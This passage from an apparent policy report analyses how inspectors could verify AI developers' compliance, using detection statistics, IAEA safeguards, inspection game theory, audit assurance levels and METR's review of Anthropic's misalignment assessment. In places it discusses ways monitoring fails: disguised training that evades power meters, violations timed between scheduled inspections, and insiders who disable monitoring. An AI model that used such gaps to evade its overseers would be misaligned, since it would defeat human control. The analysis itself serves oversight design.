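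By Darapaneni and colleagues' own figures, perfect detection would raise the chance of finding a violation in a single audit only from 32 to 40 per cent, while inspecting all 20 controls would raise it to 80 per cent. These figures don't quite support their conclusion that better detection or better targeting matters more than extra auditors.

A sensitivity of 80 per cent may also be optimistic for AI work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors still missed 73.5 per cent of the planted problems after 90 minutes. At that rate, three audits would catch the defective control in the example about 29 per cent of the time.

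Repeating an audit helps only if the violation, or evidence of it, still exists. A defective control may stay defective for years, so a later audit can still find it. But a forbidden computing job may finish in a week, and an audit the following year can detect it only from the records it left.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the inspectors could examine all 10,000 jobs without error and found no violations. They would know that this year's jobs were lawful, but they would know much less about next year's, because a company that breaks the rules occasionally will also have years without violations.

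After checking *n* jobs and finding no violation, an inspector can be 95 per cent confident only that the underlying rate of violations is no higher than about 3/*n*. If each job has a chance *r* of being forbidden, the chance of *n* lawful jobs in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three, and it works for *n* above about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths as conclusive evidence of safety.

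If inspectors check all 10,000 jobs a company runs in a year and find no violations, the 95 per cent upper limit on its violation rate is 3 in 10,000, or an average of three violations a year. A company with that average would still have no violations in about one year in twenty. If inspectors checked only 100 of those jobs and found no violations, the limit would be 3 per cent, or about 300 violations a year.

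These are upper limits, not estimates, so a clean record does not imply that a company probably commits three violations a year. A regulator may have good reasons to think the true rate is far lower, such as knowledge of the company's staff and incentives, but then its confidence comes from those reasons and the clean record adds little.

Inspections alone would take a very long time to show that violations are rare enough. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that a company commits no more than one violation a century, inspectors would have to check 3 million jobs, or 300 years' worth, without finding a violation. They could finish in 30 years by pooling the records of ten companies, but only if they assumed that all ten are equally trustworthy, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

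### False alarms

Software can examine far more jobs than people can, but when violations are rare enough, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. This is called the base-rate problem. Suppose a detector flags 99 per cent of forbidden jobs and only 1 per cent of lawful ones. If one job in 10,000 is forbidden, the detector will almost certainly flag it, along with about 100 lawful ones. An investigator who opens any one of these cases has about a 1 per cent chance of finding a real violation. If a company runs 10,000 jobs a year and only one forbidden job in ten years, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for each true one.

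The detector is still very useful because it reduces the inspectors' work from 10,000 jobs to about 100, with a 99 per cent chance that the forbidden one is among them. If each investigation costs $50,000, the false alarms cost about $5 million a year, far less than the trillion dollars a catastrophe could cost. The effect on people may be a bigger problem than the money. Investigators who have closed 99 false alarms in a row may not look hard at the hundredth, and a company that has to open its confidential work to outsiders 100 times a year will press for a less sensitive detector.

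*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that anyone can achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging everything, so a claim about sensitivity means little without the false-alarm rate.

Recent experiments give some idea of real error rates. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current supplied to a single AI chip and flagged activity that didn't resemble the operator's declared work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of tests, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

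That is an excellent result for one chip, but at the same rate a cluster of 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could respond only when many chips raised alarms at once, as they presumably would during a large training run. Kimpson did not test this, and a small forbidden job might set off only a few alarms.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because the test was short. The monitor raised no alarms during 0.475 hours in which the chip was generating text as declared. The rule of three works for hours as well as for jobs, so the true rate could be as high as 3/0.475, or 6.3 alarms an hour. Kimpson reports the same upper limit.

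A monitor that raises no alarms may not be working. When Kimpson gave the monitor a faulty record of what permitted work looks like, it missed all 188 episodes it should have caught and raised no alarms on declared work. Inspectors can guard against this by running some training themselves and checking whether the monitor detects it, although a monitor that passes an easy test may still fail a harder one.

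### Combining several checks

Inspectors can also use several different checks. If six independent checks each miss half of all violations, the chance that all six miss a given violation is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification, ranging from security features in chips to interviews with staff. Nobody knows how much each layer would miss, and according to the paper, many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

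The figure of 1.6 per cent assumes that the six checks fail independently. Suppose instead that all six miss one violation in ten for a shared reason, such as relying on the same incomplete list of data centres. If each check still misses half of all violations overall, it must miss about 44 per cent of the rest. The chance that all six fail is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44⁶, or about 11 per cent, and adding more checks with the same weakness cannot bring it below 10 per cent.

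Some of the proposed layers seem to share weaknesses. For example, a whistleblower programme and staff interviews will both fail if everyone who knows about a violation is loyal to whoever ordered it.

*Who Audits Whom* measures the value of a second reviewer by its chance of catching faults the first reviewer missed. Suppose two reviewers each miss half of all faults. If their mistakes are independent, 25 per cent of faults get past both, so the second reviewer catches half of what the first missed. If 45 per cent get past both, the second catches only a tenth of what the first missed. Testing the reviewers separately would not reveal the difference, because each would catch half the faults in either case.

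The same problem arises when inspectors repeat one check many times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre. When the operator made no effort to hide training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Against the best disguise they tried, it missed up to 73 per cent of the five-minute windows. If the windows were independent, checking twenty of them, which takes less than two hours, would catch 99.8 per cent of these runs. Over a full day, the method caught at least 87 per cent. Part of the shortfall is due to a stricter false-alarm limit for the full day, 0.1 per cent per run. The rest is presumably because a run that is hard to detect in one window is also hard to detect in the next.

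Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. Suppose each of the six checks wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful jobs, independently of the others. If one flag is enough to start an investigation, the 10,000 jobs will produce about 585 false alarms a year. Requiring two checks to agree reduces that to about 15 but raises the chance of missing a violation from 1.6 to 11 per cent.

### Finding a violation in time

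When a violation could cause irreversible harm, inspectors need to detect it early enough to prevent that harm. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades, because a government that takes plutonium from a civilian plant might have a bomb before anyone next counts the stock. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore sets goals for how much missing material its inspectors should be able to detect, how soon, and with what probability.

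A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* lists it as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The time needed to turn nuclear material into weapon components depends on how much processing it still requires. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary set roughly matching detection goals. The goal was one month for material that is directly usable in weapons and largely free of the radioactive products of fission, such as separated plutonium. It was three months for directly usable material still in irradiated fuel, and a year for material that needs further processing,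 such as enrichment. The glossary allowed longer in countries where the agency had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear activity. A government with everything else ready could in principle turn plutonium metal into components well within the one-month detection goal.

The IAEA commonly uses detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent. Its formula for the number of items to inspect is *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up, where *N* is the number of items stored, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and *D* is the number of items someone would have to tamper with to get a significant quantity. If a store has 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, a diverter has to empty four, and inspectors need to check 44 to have a 90 per cent chance of noticing. If each container holds 8 kilograms, the diverter has to empty only one, and inspectors need to check 90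 for the same chance.

Nuclear inspectors therefore have an easier task, because a bomb takes kilograms of material, often spread over several items. Inspecting the 10,000 computing jobs is much harder if one job is enough for a violation. The numbers below show how much harder, using the same formula and assuming that inspectors always recognise a forbidden job.

| Forbidden jobs among 10,000 | Inspections for a 20% chance | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance |
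|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 70 | 228 |
| 10 | 221 | 670 | 2,057 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 |

The nuclear goals have fairly natural equivalents for some AI rules. If a rule forbids unapproved training runs above 10²⁶ operations, that threshold corresponds to the significant quantity, and the length of the run is the minimum time available to act, assuming the model is harmless until training ends. The run takes a little over three months with 30,000 chips and under ten days with 300,000, so the detection goal would have to depend on how many chips a site has, much as the IAEA's depends on the form of the material.

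Suppose inspectors visit once a month, recognise a forbidden run 80 per cent of the time, and need four days to get it stopped. To stop a ten-day run before it finishes, they must visit in the first six days. The chance of a visit in that period is about 20 per cent, so the chance of detecting the run in time is about 16 per cent. In a three-month run, at least two visits come early enough, which raises the chance to at least 96 per cent if the visits are independent. Continuous monitoring would remove the wait for the next visit. If it raised an alarm within seconds, as in Kimpson's experiment, nearly all the remaining delay would come from investigating the alarm and stopping the run.

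*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA a vital role model for governing AI computation. It notes that the agency uncovered undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. These cases show that inspectors can catch a determined government. They are weaker evidence that inspectors can do so in time to prevent harm, since North Korea later left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

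The analogy also has more basic problems. The significant quantity of plutonium was 8 kilograms in the 2001 glossary and had not changed by 2022, but a comparable figure for computation is unlikely to last as long. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, and that developers can spread one large training run across several small sites. If the computation needed halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be 32 times too high after five years, and a run that once took 30,000 chips would take fewer than 1,000.

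Nuclear accounting also relies on stolen plutonium being missing from where it used to be. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so counting models would not reveal the copy. Inspectors can count chips, but they would start from an incomplete inventory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to the companies that own them, and that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Inspecting a sample of declared chips, however large, reveals nothing about undeclared ones. For the same reason, the IAEA began to look beyond the material that governments had declared in the 1990s, after undeclared sites were discovered in some countries.

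For covert misuse and concealment, which may need little computation or none, it is hard to say what a significant quantity would even be.

The IAEA's detection levels also seem too low for a catastrophe on the scale Bostrom describes. The agency accepts that absolute assurance is impossible, and relies on the risk of early detection to deter violations. A 90 per cent chance of exposure may well deter a government that fears sanctions or war, but a violator that goes ahead anyway still has a 10 per cent chance of escaping notice.

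## How a developer may respond to inspection

The sampling calculations treat the number of violations as given. In practice, a developer can decide whether a violation is worth the risk, and inspectors can adjust their effort to what they expect the developer to do. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) recounts that game theorists began modelling this kind of conflict in about 1961, in studies of how to verify a nuclear test ban. One result of these models is that heavier penalties may not reduce violations.

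### The inspection game

In the simplest version, a developer chooses whether to comply and an inspector chooses whether to inspect, each without knowing the other's choice. The developer gains *g* from an undetected violation, but if caught, it gains nothing and incurs a penalty *F*. The inspector loses *c* by inspecting and *L* by missing a violation. An inspection always finds any violation in time to prevent the harm.

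| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | Developer 0, inspector −*c* | Developer 0, inspector 0 |
| Developer violates | Developer −*F*, inspector −*c* | Developer *g*, inspector −*L* |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer always complied, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, and the developer would then start violating the rules. The inspector would respond by inspecting, and the developer would go back to complying. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both sides choose at random.

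Suppose the inspector inspects with probability *i*. A violation then earns the developer (1 − *i*)*g* − *iF* on average, while complying earns nothing. The developer will always violate if this average is positive and always comply if it is negative. It is indifferent only when the average is zero, which requires *i* = *g*/(*g* + *F*).

If the developer violates with probability *v*, the inspector loses *vL* on average by not inspecting and *c* by inspecting, so the inspector is indifferent only when *v* = *c*/*L*. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the same derivation for police and criminals, with slightly different payoffs.

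Let *g* be $10 million, *F* $90 million, *c* $1 million and *L* $10 billion. The inspector then inspects 10 per cent of the time, and so misses nine violations in ten. The developer violates on one occasion in 10,000, the same rate that gave the hypothetical company with 10,000 jobs a 63 per cent chance of at least one forbidden job a year.

### The paradox of penalties

If the penalty doubles to $180 million, the inspection rate falls from 10 per cent to 10/190, or about 5 per cent. The violation rate is still *c*/*L*, or 0.01 per cent, because *F* does not appear in that formula. The heavier penalty makes violations less attractive, so the inspector inspects less, which exactly cancels the extra deterrence. The public saves some money on inspections, but inspectors miss about 95 per cent of violations instead of 90 per cent.

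This is the paradox of penalties. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, used it to criticize the usual economic view of crime, which treats the chance of a penalty as fixed. The *h*/*p* fine is based on the same view. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game with payoffs drawn from empirical studies and found that severity may affect offending, so the result depends on the exact payoffs.

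The violation rate depends on how much the inspector loses from a missed violation, which may be much less than society loses. An official who misses a violation that causes a $10 billion disaster might lose a job and a reputation, and might have retired by the time it happens. If the inspector's loss is only $100 million, the violation rate rises from 0.01 to 1 per cent. Society still loses $10 billion from each missed violation, so its average loss on each occasion rises from $0.9 million to $90 million.

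Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls the general pattern a "strategic incentive effect": each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. This implies that a legislature worried about violations should pay attention to the inspectors' incentives as well as the developers'. It could raise the inspectors' stake by letting the inspectorate keep the fines it collects. The violation rate would then be *c*/(*L* + *F*). With a stake of $100 million and a fine of $90 million, the rate would fall from 1 per cent to 0.53 per cent, and doubling the fine would reduce it to 0.36 per cent. Penalties would again affect the violation rate, but inspectors would also have a financial reason to accuse innocent companies.

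Rewarding developers for complying could lead to more violations. In the game that *Encouraging compliance* (2014) examines, theory predicts that fines deter violations but bonuses for compliance encourage them, presumably because an inspector who has to pay bonuses has less reason to inspect. In an experiment, fines did deter violations.

Behaviour may not settle at the equilibrium, even if the equilibrium describes the average correctly. When violations are rarer than *c*/*L*, inspectors cut back because inspections look wasteful, and violations then rise until inspecting is worthwhile again. Ishikawa and Fontanari find that in very large populations, where people copy whoever is doing better, crime and inspection cycle this way indefinitely. In smaller populations, chance eventually eliminates one of the behaviours, and very high penalties make it more likely that crime disappears. Penalties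 only just above the gain from crime also suppress it, so moderate penalties do worst.

This partly defends the ordinary view of penalties, but it is hard to apply to frontier developers because there are only a few of them and they have no long record of one another's violations to copy.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same conflict inside the training of AI models. One model solves problems and may give a persuasive wrong answer, while another decides whether to audit it. A stronger penalty for wrong answers also weakens the auditor's incentive to audit, and the equilibrium is generally unstable. Continually adjusting both models' rewards reduced false answers on programming tasks by up to 52 per cent. But this method needs many rounds in which auditors catch mistakes, and a regulator facing a single catastrophic violation would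 not have them.

### How people behave in experiments

People in laboratory experiments respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 participants play for money over 30 rounds. Half of them could steal from one another, and the rest could pay to inspect the potential thieves. The penalty was about four times as high in 15 of the rounds as in the other 15. In theory, the higher penalty should have reduced inspections from 83 to 20 per cent and left theft at 50 per cent. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too. Rauhut and Junker argue that punishment works because people are not rational enough to reach the equilibrium.

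In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016) studied employers who could inspect and employees who could shirk. In equilibrium, employers would inspect and employees would shirk 75 per cent of the time. Employers actually inspected 70 per cent of the time, but employees shirked only about 46 per cent. When employers could also spend their own money to punish or reward an employee after an inspection, shirking fell to 29 per cent. It fell to 15 per cent when they could give rewards without inspecting first. Purely selfish employers would never pay for punishments or rewards in a single round, but paying can make sense when the same two people meet repeatedly.

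The paradox also requires inspectors to inspect less when penalties rise, and they may not. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people in groups of three. One person could take money intended for the German Red Cross, and another chose how likely the taker was to get caught. That second person tended to choose a higher likelihood when a participant had deliberately chosen a higher penalty. But only four of the 151 groups with deliberately chosen penalties used the highest level, so there is little evidence about very severe penalties.

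The potential takers in that experiment knew the penalty but had to guess the chance of detection, and their guesses were wrong by 33 to 38 percentage points on average. They took less often when the penalty was higher, even though on average they didn't expect more monitoring. This suggests that raising fines can deter some violations even when developers don't expect more inspections.

These results are encouraging for ordinary enforcement, but it is less clear how far they apply to frontier developers. The participants played for small sums and often made mistakes that a company with billions at stake could pay experts to avoid. If Rauhut and Junker are right that penalties work because people reason imperfectly, penalties may work less well on organizations that make fewer such mistakes.

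### Committing to an inspection rate

An inspector can do much better by announcing an inspection rate in advance and sticking to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. At a rate of 10 per cent, the developer in the example is indifferent between complying and violating. At 11 per cent, a violation would cost the developer $1 million on average (0.89 × $10 million − 0.11 × $90 million), so it complies every time. The inspector then spends an average of $110,000 per occasion, compared with the $1 million that inspections and missed violations together cost in the original equilibrium.

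Commitment also makes penalties useful again. If the penalty doubles, the inspector can get full compliance by committing to an inspection rate just above 5.3 per cent, about half the rate needed before. The inspector's stake no longer directly affects the violation rate, but it affects whether the inspector will keep the promise.

The promise is hard to keep because the policy works so well. If the developer always complies, every inspection costs $1 million and finds nothing, so the inspector could secretly stop and lose nothing until the developer noticed. *Regulation of Pollution in the Laboratory* (Cochard, Le Gallo and Franckx, 2015) describes an experiment designed around this temptation, since an environmental agency may announce frequent inspections and then quietly skip them. A legislature could also cut the budget of an inspectorate that had found nothing for ten years.

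The inspector therefore needs to prove that inspections happen at the promised rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a "roulette wheel", or another random device, whose probabilities the developer can verify. For AI companies, the law could fix the rate and a public lottery could select the sites or jobs to inspect, so that the inspectorate would have no discretion to skip them.

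If inspections can miss violations, the inspector has to inspect more often. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes the efficiency of an inspection in its general version of the game. If each inspection finds a violation with probability *d*, the inspector has to commit to an inspection rate above *g*/(*d*(*g* + *F*)). In the sabotage experiment described earlier, human auditors missed 73.5 per cent of the planted problems. If inspectors missed the same share of violations, the necessary rate in the example would rise from 10 to about 38 per cent. If *d* is less than *g*/(*g* + *F*), even inspecting every time will not deter the developer.

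Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend the idea to inspections that can raise false alarms, and note that various international safeguards systems already tell the inspected party the procedure in advance. False alarms make compliance less attractive, so deterring violations requires more frequent inspections. If one in five inspections of a compliant developer leads to a false accusation that costs it $50 million, the inspection rate has to rise from just above 10 per cent to just above 11.1 per cent. This increase is small, but it would be much larger if false accusations were frequent and cost nearly as much as real penalties.

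*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to an AI company that has to remove people's personal data from a trained model. The company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data. The auditor runs several imperfect tests and, if the company fails any of them, fines it and orders a correction. Lin, Ding and colleagues prove that the auditor gets better value for money by disclosing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping this secret.

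Two of their assumptions limit what this shows about catastrophic violations. The first is that less thorough removal is easier to detect, which makes the worst violations the most visible. This is often false of covert misuse. The second is that the auditor can order the company to remove the data properly afterwards, but nobody can order a company to undo an irreversible disaster.

### Random and scheduled inspections

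If a developer knows that inspectors will come only on the first day of each quarter, it can start and finish a violation between visits without risk of being caught, provided the violation leaves no evidence. Inspectors can remove this safe period by visiting at random and announcing only the rate of visits, not the dates. But random visits can leave long gaps by chance. With an 11 per cent chance of a visit each month, about a quarter of years would have no visits.

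Whether scheduled or random visits work better depends on how long a violation, or the evidence of it, lasts. Suppose inspectors can make four visits a year on average and always recognise a violation that is under way when they visit. Scheduled visits every three months will catch any violation that lasts three months. Random visits, with a one in three chance of a visit each month, will catch it about 70 per cent of the time. If a violation fits within one month and a visit at any point in that month is enough to catch it, random visits have a one in three chance of doing so, while scheduled visits may have none. Using both seems sensible, with scheduled visits for large training runs and permanent records, and random visits for shorter work.

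A random schedule can still become predictable if the developer knows how many inspections are left. In von Stengel's model, an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections randomly over a longer period, and the developer can count them. If the inspector commits to a randomized strategy and announces it in advance, the developer complies while any inspections remain and violates once they have run out.

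By his formulas, a developer that faces one inspection in twelve months and a penalty nine times the gain has a 52 per cent chance that the inspection will come early enough to leave it a safe month. Two inspections reduce that chance to 22 per cent, and three to about 7 per cent. If the inspectorate instead drew lots separately each month, with an 11 per cent chance of inspection, it would make only 1.3 visits a year on average and would never leave a safe month. It would need a flexible budget, since about one year in thirty would require four or more visits.

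Inspectors can also make more frequent visits to companies with bad records. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested a model in which regulators move firms between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. The threat of moving to the stricter group could explain why many firms comply even though inspections are rare. However, compliance in their experiment changed less sharply than the model predicted. A policy like this also gives the fewest inspections to companies with clean records, including any that are planning a first violation.

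### A developer that expects to win everything

Inspector leadership requires an inspector that can make a credible commitment and has a good idea of the developer's payoffs, and a developer that fears the penalty. These conditions may hold fairly well when an ordinary company is weighing a $10 million gain, but they are much harder to meet when a developer believes one act would give it control of a huge market or a government.

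A developer that needs only one successful violation can wait for a year in which the inspectorate fails to hold its promised inspection lottery. Holding the lottery in nine years out of ten will deter most ordinary violations, but this developer can act in the tenth if it learns of the lapse. To prevent this, the lottery would have to continue through budget cuts, changes of government and long periods in which inspectors found nothing.

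The inspector also has to estimate how much the managers expect to gain from a violation, and that gain may be mostly imagined. With a penalty of $90 million, an 11 per cent inspection rate deters only violations that would earn the developer less than about $11 million. The table shows the inspection rate needed to deter violations with much larger gains, assuming every inspection finds the violation in time. The two larger penalties are the values used earlier for a company that expects to lose a race and for Anthropic.

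| Gain the developer expects | Penalty of $90 million | Penalty of $50 billion | Penalty of $1.75 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 99.1% | 17% | 0.6% |
| $1 trillion | 99.99% | 95% | 36% |
| $10 trillion | 99.999% | 99.5% | 85% |

When the required detection rate is close to 100 per cent, deterrence adds very little. Inspectors who examine nearly everything and recognise every violation in time will stop violations themselves, whatever the developer thinks of the penalty. If they are less reliable, the developer may risk a violation.

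Fear of the penalty is the weakest of the three conditions. If a developer has almost nothing left to lose, *F* is close to zero and no inspection rate below 100 per cent will deter it. If it expects a successful violation to put it beyond the law, only the chance of being caught before it succeeds can deter it. The monthly visits described earlier had about a 16 per cent chance of stopping a ten-day training run in time. They would therefore deter only violations with an expected gain below about 19 per cent of the penalty, or about $330 billion if the penalty is $1.75 trillion.

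Better-designed incentives do not remove this problem. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (*Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, 2026) ask when a regulator that can test only a model's outputs could keep every non-compliant company out of the market without driving away compliant ones. In their scheme, companies pay a fee to enter the market and receive a licence that lets them earn more if their test results are good. The fee and the licences have to make entry profitable for compliant companies and unprofitable for the rest.

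Singh and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the set of failing results is closed and convex, which roughly means that any random mixture of failing models also counts as failing. A checklist that requires companies to pass every item will usually break this condition, even if each item alone would satisfy it. The proof also assumes that companies care about their expected earnings under the licence. Singh and colleagues state that their mechanism does not physically restrict anyone, so a developer that expected to gain a trillion dollars outside the licence could pay the fee.

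## What audits of AI companies can and cannot establish

An audit is an examination of a company's systems, records and controls by people who did not run those systems. Illinois will soon require audits of large frontier developers, and six big companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. The word "audit" can mean anything from three weeks of testing one model to several years inside a company. Most of these audits can catch carelessness, but very few could catch a single violation that a company was trying to hide.

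### Models, frameworks and companies

The simplest outside check is to test a model. Testers give it questions and tasks, perhaps with its safety filters switched off, and see whether it can, for example, write working code for a cyberattack. Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but it provides weaker evidence that a model is safe, because the testers may fail to draw out an ability the model has. It also provides no information about models the testers never saw.

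In a compliance review, the reviewer checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework. If the company promised a pathogen test before every release, the reviewer looks for the result, its date and the name of whoever approved the release. A company with a vague framework will pass easily because the reviewer has little to check.

An audit of the whole organisation covers who can start a training run, who can override a refusal, and what happens to an unwelcome test result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this level matters most, because an auditor can be right about one part of a company but wrong about the company as a whole. It describes four such mistakes, which it calls "abstraction errors". An auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier model runs internally. The company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool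 after the auditor has left. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the servers that store its models exposed to thieves.

METR came to a similar view from running a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) working inside those companies. In its June progress report, METR (2026) judged that periodic assessments of a company were more promising than assessments of one model at its release.

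Tests of a released model will miss some of the violations that this report is mainly about. They will not find a second model that the company trained without permission. They also will not find an executive who misuses a lawful model, since the model may be working exactly as its developers intended. A compliance review might find a concealed test result, but only if the reviewer can compare the published summary with the original data.

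### Testing the controls

An auditor who samples the hypothetical company's 10,000 jobs will probably miss the one forbidden job. Checking whether the company's own controls would have stopped or recorded such a job takes much less work than examining nearly all 10,000.

Suppose the company has software that blocks any large job without an approval. The auditor submits 59 unapproved test jobs, and the software blocks all of them. If the software let through 5 per cent of such jobs, the chance of 59 blocks in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the software misses fewer than one in twenty unapproved jobs. With 299 successful tests, the limit would be one in a hundred. This is the rule of three again, but because the auditor supplies the violations, it doesn't matter how rare real ones are.

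An audit's test result holds only for violations that resemble the tests. The people best placed to commit a catastrophic violation may also have authority over the controls. If a third of real violations would come from someone who can switch off the monitoring software, and the software misses 5 per cent of the others, it will miss about 37 per cent overall. A good auditor would therefore spend much of the time checking who can grant exceptions, whether that person can do it alone, and whether that person can edit the log.

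Planted tests work well for software that limits the size of training runs. An auditor can also test how a company handles bad news by picking a sample of alarming test results and checking whether each one reached the board and the published report. Controls against covert misuse are harder to test, because the forbidden act may differ from thousands of permitted ones only in its purpose.

If the controls pass, the auditor can conclude that the company would probably have noticed a violation of the kind tested if there had been one. To find out whether anyone committed such a violation, the auditor still depends on the company to disclose what its controls detected.

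### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers would know how far they can rely on an audit. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | A conclusion it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of a model and read a small number of internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
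| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Auditors get partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, records of computing use and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Auditors get full access to every model and can examine anything | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties and compromised hardware | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size |
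| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Auditors use tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Evasion techniques that even well-funded designers of verification have not thought of | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model they examined is the one the public uses. But they still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. If they are looking for a covert violation, they are therefore assuming most of what the audit was supposed to find out.

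AAL-3 is the first level at which audits are resistant to deception. Even there, auditors can find large undisclosed training runs only if the company's computing use has been properly accounted for, and Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical outsider would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high. They design AAL-4 for such an outsider, compare it to arms treaty verification, and expect it to need government involvement. It is also the only level at which they expect auditors to detect violations of key safety assumptions before significant harm could occur, which is the timely detection that nuclear inspectors aim for.

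For the company with 10,000 jobs, the audit level needed to find the forbidden job depends on that job's size. An AAL-3 audit should detect a run of 10²⁶ operations, but only AAL-4 offers much hope of detecting a brief adjustment to an existing model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even if companies fully adopted this advice, audits would for now do little to detect covert violations.

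Audits are inexpensive by the standards of the industry. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two higher levels several million dollars a year. Even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer under the state laws would spend only about 1 per cent of its revenue on an audit costing $5 million a year. The obstacles to auditing are mostly technology, access and trust. Still, an AAL-2 audit costs about as much as the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, so a company that cared only about such fines would have little reason to buy one.

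### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made some minor changes after Anthropic commented on the draft but did not change its conclusions.

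Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they credited the models' limited abilities much more than the company's safeguards or alignment training. A model that is unable to cause a disaster is safe for now, even if it would cause one given the ability.

Jurkovic and colleagues were much less satisfied with the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

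The doubt about the methods limits how much a finding of low risk should reassure an outsider. Suppose the outsider initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high, and the methods never raise a false alarm. If the methods would detect a high risk 90 per cent of the time, a finding of low risk reduces that chance to about 2.4 per cent. If they would detect it only a quarter of the time, the same finding reduces it to about 16 per cent, even though the company publishes the same reassuring sentence in both cases.

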